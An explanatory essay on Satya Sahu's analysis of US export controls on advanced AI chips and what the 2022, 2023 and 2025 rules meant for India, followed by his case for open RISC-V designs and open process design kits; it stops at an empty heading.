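# Satya Sahu on US export controls on advanced AI chips

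## Who Satya Sahu is, and what the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Satya Shoova Sahu, who worked on semiconductors and AI governance at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, has written about the controls from the standpoint of India, which they also affect.

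The Takshashila Institution's profile *Satya Shoova Sahu* says that Sahu has a bachelor's degree in arts and law from the National Law School of India University and Takshashila's graduate certificate in technology and policy, a course in which he later taught modules on semiconductors and AI governance. He was a research analyst in the institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme and curated its newsletter, *Technopolitik*. He seems to have left, since the profile describes the job in the past tense and the programme's page, which includes work from 2026, does not list him on the team. He was the sole author of a May 2024 survey of hardware backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses deliberately built into chips. Most of his other chip work is co-authored. He wrote with Amit Kumar on China's older "legacy" chips and, separately, with Rijesh Panicker and with Pranay Kotasthane on open chip technology.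 He wrote with Ashwin Prasad on AI chips and, in two *Technopolitik* posts in January 2025, on the AI Diffusion Framework, the US rule of that month on AI chip exports worldwide. His signed analysis on record covers later rules and responses to them, rather than the 2022 and 2023 rules.

In June 2023, Kotasthane wrote in *Technopolitik* that international regimes had denied India nuclear and space technology during the Cold War, and that Indians came to see the United States as a technology denier. In Kotasthane's account, the 2005 civil nuclear deal began to improve that view, and by 2023 technology had become central to the partnership. For Indian readers, a US licence rule aimed at China therefore also raises the question of how the United States could use the same powers against India.

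### Why chips, and how American rules reach Taiwan

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's output. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Specialised chips, called accelerators, do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. In *A Primer on AI Chips*, Prasad and Sahu (2024) attribute the demand for these chips to the computation that machine learning needs, and warn against relying on a single vendor. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the research group Epoch AI ranks them as the most important physical input to AI and notes that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

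A large model can't be trained on one chip, so developers spread the model and its training data over thousands. These chips have to exchange partial results after every step before the next can start, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work. Training speed therefore depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips pass data to one another. The first US rule set a numerical threshold for each of these speeds.

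The rules also reach chips made outside the United States. Nvidia, which dominates the market, designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so a shipment to China need never pass through the United States. BIS controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. An item made abroad falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines, and chip designers everywhere use American software, so in practice the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip, whoever designs it. A manufacturer that ships without a licence risks penalties and, worse for its business, losing access to those machines and that software. *All In*, a report by Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) for the consultancy Rhodium Group, describes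 the United States as "the de facto regulator of the global semiconductor industry". That seems a fair description of the legal position. US export law covers these chips whether they are going to Mumbai or Shanghai, and whether they need a licence depends only on the rules BIS writes.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS said the first rule aimed to make it harder for China to buy, or produce for itself, some of the most powerful chips "used in military applications", according to the agency's own summary, cited in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts that part of the policy had come out five weeks earlier, on 1 September, when news broke of restrictions that blocked Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their best AI chips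 to China, and that weeks of confusion followed.

The restrictions are much broader than their stated military purpose. BIS tests the chip and pays little attention to which Chinese buyer wants it, so a video company in Shanghai needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. This approach has a practical justification, since US officials can hardly track a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. But the military reason was probably not the only one. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the rule the most expansive export control action in decades and cites a remark by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States had previously kept to a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted as large a lead as possible, an aim that covers civilian AI as well.

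For chips, the rule set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

- its computing power, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more;
- its links to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.

BIS later named the first quantity total processing performance (TPP). The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would overstate the performance of a chip that handles only very short ones. Multiplying by the bit length corrects for most of this effect.

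A ban on sales alone would give Chinese firms a strong reason to make the chips themselves, so the rule also required licences for American chipmaking tools bound for any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. The definition of "advanced" depended on the product: processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. The rule also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers.

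Chipmaking tools need people to install and repair them, and the rule also restricted what those people could do. "US persons", including American companies and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, now needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at a Chinese plant, even if every machine and part in the plant came from outside the United States. An American engineer employed by a Chinese chipmaker had to get permission or stop work. The law-journal note *The United States Announces Export Controls* classes the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments.

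### How the A800 escaped

The chip that the thresholds fitted most closely was Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020. Nvidia publishes a speed of 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The calculation is

312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is just over the line of 4,800. The result does not change for 8-bit numbers, on which the chip is twice as fast: 624 × 8 is also 4,992. (Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for data in which many of the numbers are zero. These do not count.) The A100's links carry 600 GB/s, exactly the second threshold. It met both conditions and needed a licence.

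Within months Nvidia had the A800 ready for Chinese customers. It had the same computing power as the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, but its links were slower, at 400 GB/s. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so the slower links were enough to exempt the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, used the same gap with a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

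A hypothetical example shows roughly how much performance a Chinese buyer lost. Suppose that in each training step a chip calculates for 100 milliseconds and then sends 3 gigabytes to its neighbours. The A100 can send 300 GB/s in one direction, so the transfer takes 10 milliseconds and the step takes 110. The A800 sends 200 GB/s, so the transfer takes 15 milliseconds and the step takes 115, less than 5% longer. If Nvidia had instead been required to cut the chip's calculation speed by a third and leave the links alone, the step would have taken 160 milliseconds, about 45% longer than on the A100. The loss on the A800 grows when chips have more data to exchange. With 15 gigabytes to send, the step takes 175 milliseconds, compared with 150 on the A100. Good engineers can hide part of the delay by having the chip calculate while it sends data.

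BIS came to a similar view. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS judged such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and notes that Nvidia had designed them legally. It is hard to call this evasion in any strict sense, because BIS had published a test with two conditions and Nvidia, which had a large market in China, built chips that met only one.

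### The rule of 17 October 2023

A year later BIS replaced the test with one that ignored link speed, so the A800 and H800 were no longer exempt. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China.

That alone would still have let a designer split a powerful chip into smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell customers more of them. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. A chip also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If a designer cuts it in half, each half has a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but the area also halves, so the density stays at 6.04 and both halves still need a licence. Only when the chip is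 cut into quarters, each with a TPP of 1,248, do the pieces no longer need a licence, and the customer then has to buy and connect four chips instead of one.

BIS created a second tier for less powerful data-centre chips that fell below these thresholds. Exporters could sell them to China if they notified the agency in advance and it did not object. The new test's third criterion, after power and density, was the chip's market. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a gaming chip, was controlled only if its TPP was 4,800 or more.

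The table applies both tests to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published figures.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
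| L4 | 64 | 1,936 | 6.6 | No | Yes |

The L4 is an unusual chip to restrict. It is a small, economical card that companies buy mostly to run finished models and process video, and its TPP is well under half the A100's. The density measure covers it because its performance is high for its size. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis was surprised, and judged the L4 to be far below anything that even China hawks wanted to restrict. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to stop the training of very large models. From BIS's perspective, though, buyers who couldn't get the larger chips would order efficient small ones by the thousand, and a density threshold that exempted the L4 would also exempt its successors.

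The Rhodium Group report interprets the package as a message to chip designers that developing a high-performance chip for China is not worthwhile, because the rules will be extended to cover it. The timing reinforced that message. The rules were due to take effect on 17 November, but the law firm Simpson Thacher, in *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), cites a 24 October filing in which Nvidia reported that the government had told it the licence requirement already applied to some of its products.

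A second rule, issued the same day, listed more types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for etching, for depositing thin layers and for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. It also loosened the limits on US persons by exempting individuals who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or in close partner countries. A third measure put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence. BIS also said that contract manufacturers should suspect a chip design needs a licence if it has 50 billion or more transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and the customer ordering it is from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

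The most significant change outside China was that the rules covered more countries. Restricted chips had still been reaching China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that blacklisted bodies, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained them through smugglers or rented them through cloud services, and it puts the number of restricted chips already in China at about 40,000 to 50,000. BIS responded by requiring licences to export advanced chips to more than forty further countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and chipmaking tools to 21 others under US arms embargoes. Companies headquartered in China needed a licence for the chips wherever they wanted to install them, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries.

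BIS leaned towards approving applications for most of the newly listed countries, so the licence served more as a check on where the chips went than as a ban. But buyers in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam who had no dispute with the US government now had to wait for its permission. India was on neither list. Indian companies could still buy A100s and H100s without a licence, and BIS first proposed limiting how many in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025.

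## What the January 2025 rule meant for India

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The 2022 and 2023 rules had covered chips bound for China and for countries through which they might reach it. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then waived the requirement or rationed access by destination and quantity. According to the framework, the earlier worry was that even a small number of chips could help a hostile military, but training the most advanced models takes enormous clusters, so BIS wanted to limit how much computing power could build up outside the United States and its close allies.

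The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked for use in those countries. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, fell into a middle group with quotas.

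To join the favoured group, a country needed safeguards against the diversion of technology and an environment in which its companies would use advanced AI to further interests it shared with the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says India was excluded, despite its close strategic and trade ties with Washington, because of its legacy of nonalignment. Ajay Shah's *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected* mentions a more specific grievance, American alarm at reports that an Indian company had imported 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and resold them to Russian buyers for $300 million.

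### Four routes to a chip

Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao (who also publishes as Ashwin Prasad) introduced the rule to readers of Technopolitik on 16 January and returned to India's quotas two weeks later. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (Sahu and Rao 2025) describes four ways Indian companies could obtain GPUs.

They call National Validated End User (NVEU) status the cornerstone. A company that owned the chips in a data centre would apply once, and after approval exporters could supply it without a separate licence for each shipment, up to a cap that rose over time. BIS set the caps in TPP, but most commentators discuss them in "H100-equivalents", calculated by dividing a cap by an H100's TPP of about 15,800. An NVEU could have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s installed by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose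 these levels to keep approved companies about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

A company without that status could ask for a one-time licence. These licences counted towards a national quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, which the US could raise to up to 100,000 if it reached an agreement with India on protecting the chips. BIS would normally approve applications until the quota ran out and refuse them afterwards. Sahu and Rao point out that the quota did not refresh each year and that BIS had announced no figures beyond 2027, which made long-term planning harder. The quota also did not depend on a country's population, so it came to about one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 180 in Switzerland.

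Any company in the middle group could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country quota. Sahu and Rao consider this too little to train advanced models. That is true of the largest models of 2025, but 1,700 chips running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little under six months. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took around that many.

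| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Whose limit it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVEU status | 1,582,500,000 by end of 2025; 4,272,750,000 by end of 2026; 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 100,000; 270,000; 320,000 | Each approved company, in each country |
| One-time licence | 790,000,000 for 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that with an agreement | 50,000, or up to 100,000 | The whole country |
| Small-order exemption | 26,900,000 a year | 1,700 | Each company |

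The fourth route, the general validated end-user authorisation, dates from 2007. Sahu and Rao doubt its relevance now that India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and they find its relation to the new caps unclear. The rule names China and India as the only two destinations for this authorisation, but its table of company caps covers only NVEUs. Given this uncertainty, an Indian company would have been unwise to plan a data centre around the authorisation.

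### Why 50,000 was not the ceiling

The rule's limit of 50,000 chips for India applied only to companies that wanted more than 1,700 chips a year and had no special status, though headlines tended to treat it as the most India could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that once a company became a National Validated End User (NVEU), it had its own allocation and its chips no longer counted against the host country's. Several NVEUs could operate in one country, each with a full allocation.

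If two Indian companies had won NVEU status and filled their allocations in 2027, they would have had 640,000 H100-equivalents between them. The country quota would have added 50,000, and ten smaller firms each importing 1,700 a year for three years would have added another 51,000. The total of 741,000 is nearly fifteen times the supposed ceiling of 50,000. According to Sahu and Rao, the government's IndiaAI Mission was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide.

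Sahu and Rao leave out another route, probably because it was not open to Indian companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "universal" status for trusted companies from the United States and the favoured allies. An American cloud company with this status could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in India, also outside the country quota.

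All of this depended on American approval. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any Indian company would become an NVEU without assurances between the two governments, and the text of the rule supports their view. Under one passage the United States only "may" seek such assurances, but the guidelines for applicants require an arrangement between the governments for NVEU status. Without one, 50,000 would have been close to a firm limit for an Indian company planning a large data centre.

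Sahu and Rao compare the caps with two American clusters. The 2027 allocation for one company would have been about three times the size of Colossus, the 100,000-chip facility of Elon Musk's company xAI. They also write, incorrectly, that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 350,000 H100s. Meta's own paper on the model reports up to 16,000 for the largest version, and 350,000 was the number of H100s Meta aimed to have across the whole company by the end of 2024. The correction helps their argument, since even the basic country quota would have been about three times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.

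An NVEU in India would have needed further permission from BIS to train a closed model (one whose trained parameters the developer keeps private) with 10²⁶ operations or more. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would reach that threshold in about 29 days. An Indian company could therefore have owned a cluster the size of Colossus and still have needed BIS's permission to use it for the kind of work Colossus does. Sahu and Rao do not mention this restriction, which might have mattered more than the cap to a company hoping to compete with the leading American developers.

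### What happens when the chips improve

Because the caps were set in TPP, the number of chips allowed depended on the model. Sahu and Rao estimate that Nvidia's B200 has about 2.2 times the TPP of its predecessor, the H100, and that an NVEU could therefore install about 43,500 B200s in 2025 instead of 100,000 H100s. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a ratio of 2.2 would allow about 45,500 B200s.

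The official cap settles the matter. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis's figures, converts 50,000 H100s into 21,988 B200s, which implies a TPP of 36,000 for each B200. The calculation for the end of 2025 is

1,582,500,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 43,960.

Sahu and Rao's chip count was thus about 1% too low, and their ratio should have been nearer 2.27.

They also warn that buying B200s could exhaust "India's TPP allocation" faster and force a choice between quality and quantity. This seems mistaken. The allocation in the example belongs to the company, not to India, and 43,960 B200s have the same total TPP as 100,000 H100s, so the company would get the same computing power from fewer chips.

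The main difficulty with a fixed quota is that everyone else keeps buying better chips. CSIS calculates that the country quota would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 chips of the sort it expected by 2027. India would still have been entitled to the same amount of computing, but this would have been a shrinking share of what a leading developer used. The rule more than tripled the NVEU caps between the end of 2025 and 2027 to allow for this, but kept the country quota the same.

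### Alignment and its price

Sahu and Rao's main argument is that the framework "generously rewards alignment with U.S. strategic interests". They say the US could relax India's limits if the two countries cooperated more closely, or tighten them if India's controls were lax, for example if it allowed re-exports to Russia. They add that Indian companies which built data centres as NVEUs would tie themselves to American technology and find it costly and impractical to switch later to an alternative such as Huawei's.

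The rule supports this more strongly than they say. An applicant for NVEU status had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in China, so turning away from Chinese suppliers was a requirement and not just a likely result. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement between them, BIS could revoke the status of every NVEU in the country. An Indian company could then have lost its route to new chips because of a diplomatic dispute, even if it had done nothing wrong.

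It is less clear how much dependence the rule would have created. Indian data centres were already buying Nvidia chips before January 2025 because those were the best available, and most would presumably have kept buying them. The rule added a legal barrier to switching away and gave Washington a means to reward or punish.

NVEUs would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security standard for cloud services, and pay for an outside assessment every year. The rule banned windows in the server area and required either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators would also have had to report their chips and customers to BIS twice a year. Sahu and Rao expected American cloud giants to meet these standards easily and smaller Indian operators to struggle. They also expected trouble for Indian companies in other sectors that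 still relied on Chinese suppliers.

Their further worry that Indian regulators could not track TPP in real time looks overdone, because the rule made licence applicants add up the TPP of each order and BIS planned to publish each country's running total.

They advised New Delhi to prioritize NVEU applications for strategic AI projects in the short term, since these offered the best chance to show that India was a reliable partner. They wanted the government to negotiate assurances through iCET, a US–India technology initiative, and the Quad, which also includes Japan and Australia, and to help Indian companies pay for compliance. They recommended exploring open alternatives such as RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, only in the long term. The advice is pragmatic but a little uncomfortable, because pursuing NVEU applications would have deepened the dependence that open alternatives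 were supposed to reduce.

### Would the limits have mattered?

Others expected India to run short of chips much sooner. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports on a meeting of officials, companies and experts that Carnegie India held in April 2025. An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed the 50,000 cap, because demand for newer chips to run AI systems was growing and the cap allowed only about 17,000 of those. The executive added that the 7% limit could hold back American cloud companies that already had a large presence in India. Chaudhuri and Mohanty recommended caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States.

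The unnamed executive has an interest in the matter because their company sells chips. But Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which was otherwise sympathetic to the framework's basic structure, also judged that India would probably reach the cap quickly and deserved a higher one. Neither piece forecasts Indian demand. Both refer to the country quota, so they conflict with Sahu and Rao's account less than they appear to. India could have used up its quota of 50,000 and still had room under company allocations, if Washington had granted any.

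Shah took the opposite view, that the limits made no important difference to India's growth. India's economic success rests on service exports, worth $341 billion in 2023–24, and the people who produce them mostly work on clients' systems, which can be in data centres abroad. Indian companies could meet their own needs by renting capacity overseas, importing 1,700 H100s a year or buying less powerful chips that the rule did not restrict. The rule mainly affected the training of large models, and Shah notes that India does little of this.

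Shah treats the NVEU allocation as a single limit shared by all Indian data-centre companies. Each company had its own limit, so Shah's case is stronger than presented. It is persuasive about export earnings over the next decade, but it does not answer Sahu and Rao's concern about who controls India's access to computing. A country can earn a lot from services and still object to needing permission for a large data centre, particularly if it hopes to train its own large models one day.

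### Rescission, and India's access since

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out who was right. *From Diffusion to Discretion*, a brief from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, calls the rescission abrupt. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* quotes the two reasons BIS gave: the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

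That assessment comes from Sahu's colleagues, not Sahu. They welcomed the repeal as good for India's strategic autonomy, but agreed that the caps were far above current demand and would have let India buy all the chips it wanted for the next few years. They worried about indirect effects. Multinationals run large in-house technology offices in India, and if those offices had to queue for chips, investment and skilled people might have moved to countries in the favoured group. Because companies were free to buy again, the colleagues suggested that the Indian government reconsider its emphasis on buying GPUs itself. Rao was wary of celebrating too soon. In *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, an article for *The Hindu*, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker expected American controls on AI to persist in other forms.

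Despite the word "rescission", the quotas seem to have remained in the regulations, unenforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. At the end of July 2025, an unofficial copy of the regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still contained the list of favoured countries. In June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement.

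Most Indian buyers can import advanced American AI chips without a licence, as they could before January 2025. The exception is a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this part of the 2023 rule still applies, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Chennai would need a licence.

Some of the pressure to stay with American technology has also continued since the quotas were repealed. Alongside the repeal, BIS warned companies in every country that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without BIS authorisation could bring criminal or administrative penalties. An Indian data centre that wanted to switch to Huawei would face this legal risk as well as the expense that Sahu and Rao described.

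Diplomacy continued in February 2025, when Narendra Modi and Donald Trump launched the TRUST initiative, which promised a joint plan to speed up the building of American AI infrastructure in India. Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, reports that the United States has also invited India to join Pax Silica, its programme for coordinating the security of AI and chip supply chains among allies and trusted partners. Mittal found that BIS was short of resources and that routine technology licences for partners such as India appeared to be taking longer as a result. Among other measures, Mittal proposes a validated end-user scheme, under which vetted Indian companies could receive controlled goods without a licence for each transaction. Sahu and Rao had advised New Delhi in January 2025 to make a similar scheme its first priority.

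## Open chip designs and open manufacturing as a way round dependence

Sahu argued for open chip technology well before he and Rao listed it as a long-term option in January 2025. *A Potential Strategy to Navigate a Fractured RISC-V Ecosystem* (Sahu and Panicker, 2023), which Takshashila published on 26 December 2023, is about the instructions that a processor understands. *How India is moving fast to becoming semiconductor ‘aatmanirbhar’* (Sahu and Kotasthane, 2024) is about the information that a chip designer needs from a factory. The Hindi word means self-reliant. The news site Firstpost published the article on 29 May 2024, and Takshashila's own version is titled *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes*.

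### What an instruction set is

A processor receives a program as a long list of numbers, each standing for a simple operation, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. The instruction set specifies which number stands for which operation. Software built for one instruction set will not run directly on a chip that uses another, so a company that changes its instruction set also has to convert its software.

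Intel and AMD control the instruction set in most personal computers, and the British company Arm controls the one in almost all phones. Anyone designing an Arm processor must pay Arm and accept its terms. RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free to use, and designers may add their own instructions. But CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* points out that Arm's customers also get technical support and liability cover, which the newer RISC-V community is still trying to match.

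A free instruction set such as RISC-V does not by itself provide a free chip. According to SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, engineers must still plan a processor that follows the specification, describe its circuits in code and use specialised software to convert the code into a physical layout. Companies can keep all of this work secret, and most do, so a RISC-V processor can be as proprietary as an Intel one.

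### The attempt to restrict American work on RISC-V

In October 2023 several members of Congress, including Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, called for limits on American companies' RISC-V work. The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground* describes this as the first major effort of its kind. A letter to the Commerce Secretary followed on 1 November, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023). The signatories argued that Washington could block licences for Western chip architectures but not for RISC-V, and that American engineers were helping to improve a technology China meant to use against US export controls. They cited a report that half of the RISC-V chips shipped worldwide in 2022 were Chinese.

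The lawmakers wanted US persons to obtain a licence before working with China on RISC-V. BIS had imposed the same requirement a year earlier on Americans working in Chinese chip plants. RISC-V International, which manages the standard, had moved from the United States to Switzerland, so CSET concluded that BIS could not stop it from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members, and could only keep Americans out. CSET expected that to backfire, as it had in 2019, when controls on Huawei drove American companies out of telecom standards bodies and BIS had to write an exception to let them back in.

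CSET also questioned whether RISC-V threatened the existing controls. Nvidia and AMD generally use in-house instruction sets for the AI chips those controls cover. RISC-V mainly competes in general-purpose processors (CPUs), which the rules did not yet restrict.

Little seems to have come of the campaign. The South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology* reports that in April 2024 the Commerce Department told the lawmakers it was reviewing the risks, but would have to be careful not to harm American companies. In a further letter, published on 30 September 2025, Warner was still asking BIS to act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). He complained that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, which are on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, and acknowledged that BIS had historically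 treated most open-source technology as outside its rules. American and Chinese companies were still cooperating on RISC-V in July 2026, according to conference remarks by an Alibaba vice-president, Qi Xiaoning, reported in Shen (2026), *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*. Qi has an interest in saying so, but a licence requirement of the kind Congress wanted would have been easy to notice.

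### Sahu and Panicker's advice to India

Sahu and Panicker wrote eight weeks after the November letter, when a restriction looked more likely than it does now. They observe that the move to Switzerland gave RISC-V less protection than it appeared to, because American members such as Google and Nvidia help develop the standard and write software for it. Washington could restrict work on RISC-V through those companies. Even the prospect of a restriction might discourage contributors and slow the work.

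Sahu and Panicker's larger worry is that RISC-V could split into incompatible versions. If a Chinese company and an American company each add a different instruction for multiplying tables of numbers, a program that relies on the Chinese instruction will fail on the American chip. Shared specifications prevent this, but only while both sides help to write them. If they stopped, Sahu and Panicker expected one family of hardware and software to follow American rules and another to follow China's lead. India would have to deal with both, because its government's programme to develop RISC-V processors draws on partners and expertise in the United States and China, and its young chip industry hopes to export.

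Sahu and Panicker recommend that India put more public money into its own RISC-V research, such as the Shakti processor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. They also want it to find partners in Europe, Japan and South Korea while still working with the United States through the Quad. They say India should use its chip companies' place in RISC-V International to argue, as China does, for keeping the standard open. They also advise it to prepare lawyers and regulators for US export rules, so that Indian organisations can keep using RISC-V without breaking those rules.

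Open technology also helps China. Sahu and Panicker respond by comparing RISC-V to the standards that let any browser read any website. They say governments can better address proliferation "at the layer of chip fabrication and development", or through specific patents, as the United States already does.

This is a good answer to the lawmakers. TPP doesn't depend on the instruction set, so a RISC-V accelerator that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer needs the same licence as an Nvidia chip of equal performance. The argument is more awkward as advice to India, which has no advanced chip factory either, because a country that controls technology through fabrication can restrict anyone who has chips made abroad. Sahu and Panicker defend the openness of RISC-V, which India can already use, but accept American control over the advanced manufacturing it can't get.

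The feared split has not happened, mainly because the restriction was never imposed. In October 2024 RISC-V International approved a common set of extensions, RVA23, which should make it easier to write software that runs on many companies' chips.

### Opening the factory's rulebook

Sahu and Kotasthane ask why India has produced few chip companies of its own when it has many skilled chip designers, including those who work there for companies such as AMD and Qualcomm. The government already helps selected start-ups and universities get design software. In their account, these start-ups and universities still lack affordable access to process design kits (PDKs).

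A PDK is the set of files a factory gives designers so that their chips will work when made there. It might specify the required width and spacing of wires, and include models of how the factory's transistors behave and a library of ready-made circuits. Each kit applies to one manufacturing process. Factories usually supply them only to customers who pay and sign a secrecy agreement.

Sahu and Kotasthane argue that closed kits hurt newcomers. Small companies may lack the money or connections to get a kit, and designers can't freely build on earlier work that depends on someone else's kit. Students learn theory without designing anything a factory could make. A government that can't inspect a kit also can't rule out a backdoor in its building blocks. An open kit would only partly solve this, because a dishonest factory could still alter a design after receiving it. Sahu and Kotasthane say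 that designing a chip from scratch at 65 nanometres, a process from the mid-2000s, costs $25 million to $30 million. They don't say how much an open kit would save, and engineers' time probably accounts for much of the cost.

Sahu and Kotasthane's model for opening process design kits (PDKs) is SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer that worked with Google to publish the PDK for its 130-nanometre process in 2020. The German institute IHP has done something similar. Sahu and Kotasthane see no good reason why India's public research facilities have not done the same.

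Sahu and Kotasthane look to Australia and Canada for ways to provide access to machines as well as files. Australia's National Fabrication Facility keeps its PDKs closed but lets researchers and companies use its equipment for a fee. Canada's CMC Microsystems provides design tools and open PDKs, and subsidises manufacturing at eight partner factories worldwide. Under their proposal for India, laboratories such as those at IIT Bombay and the Indian Institute of Science would open their equipment and PDKs to users. A consortium would collect designs and send them to the state-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali for manufacture. Sahu and Kotasthane suggest using a planned investment of 100 billion rupees in SCL, and later adding factories in friendly countries such as Singapore.

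Pooling designs saves a lot of money. If a production run costs $200,000 and 20 designs share the wafer, each team pays $10,000. India now does this on a modest scale. Abhishek (2025), in *India Democratizes Chip Fabrication With 5 MPW Runs*, reports that a national centre groups student designs every three months and sends them to SCL. At the time of that report, SCL had delivered 28 chips from 17 institutions. The government scheme behind this predates Sahu and Kotasthane's article, so their proposal didn't prompt it, but it is close to what they proposed.

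The shortage may also have shifted since the 2024 diagnosis, from process design kits (PDKs) to design software. According to Electronics For You's *India Opens Full RTL-To-GDS Design Flow For Students And Startups*, many students at smaller colleges have Indian PDKs but lack the expensive software needed to use them. The company VSD has since shown that free software can turn a design into a layout for SCL's process. Access to a kit can still come with conditions, whereas anyone may download SkyWater's.

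### What a design kit leaves out

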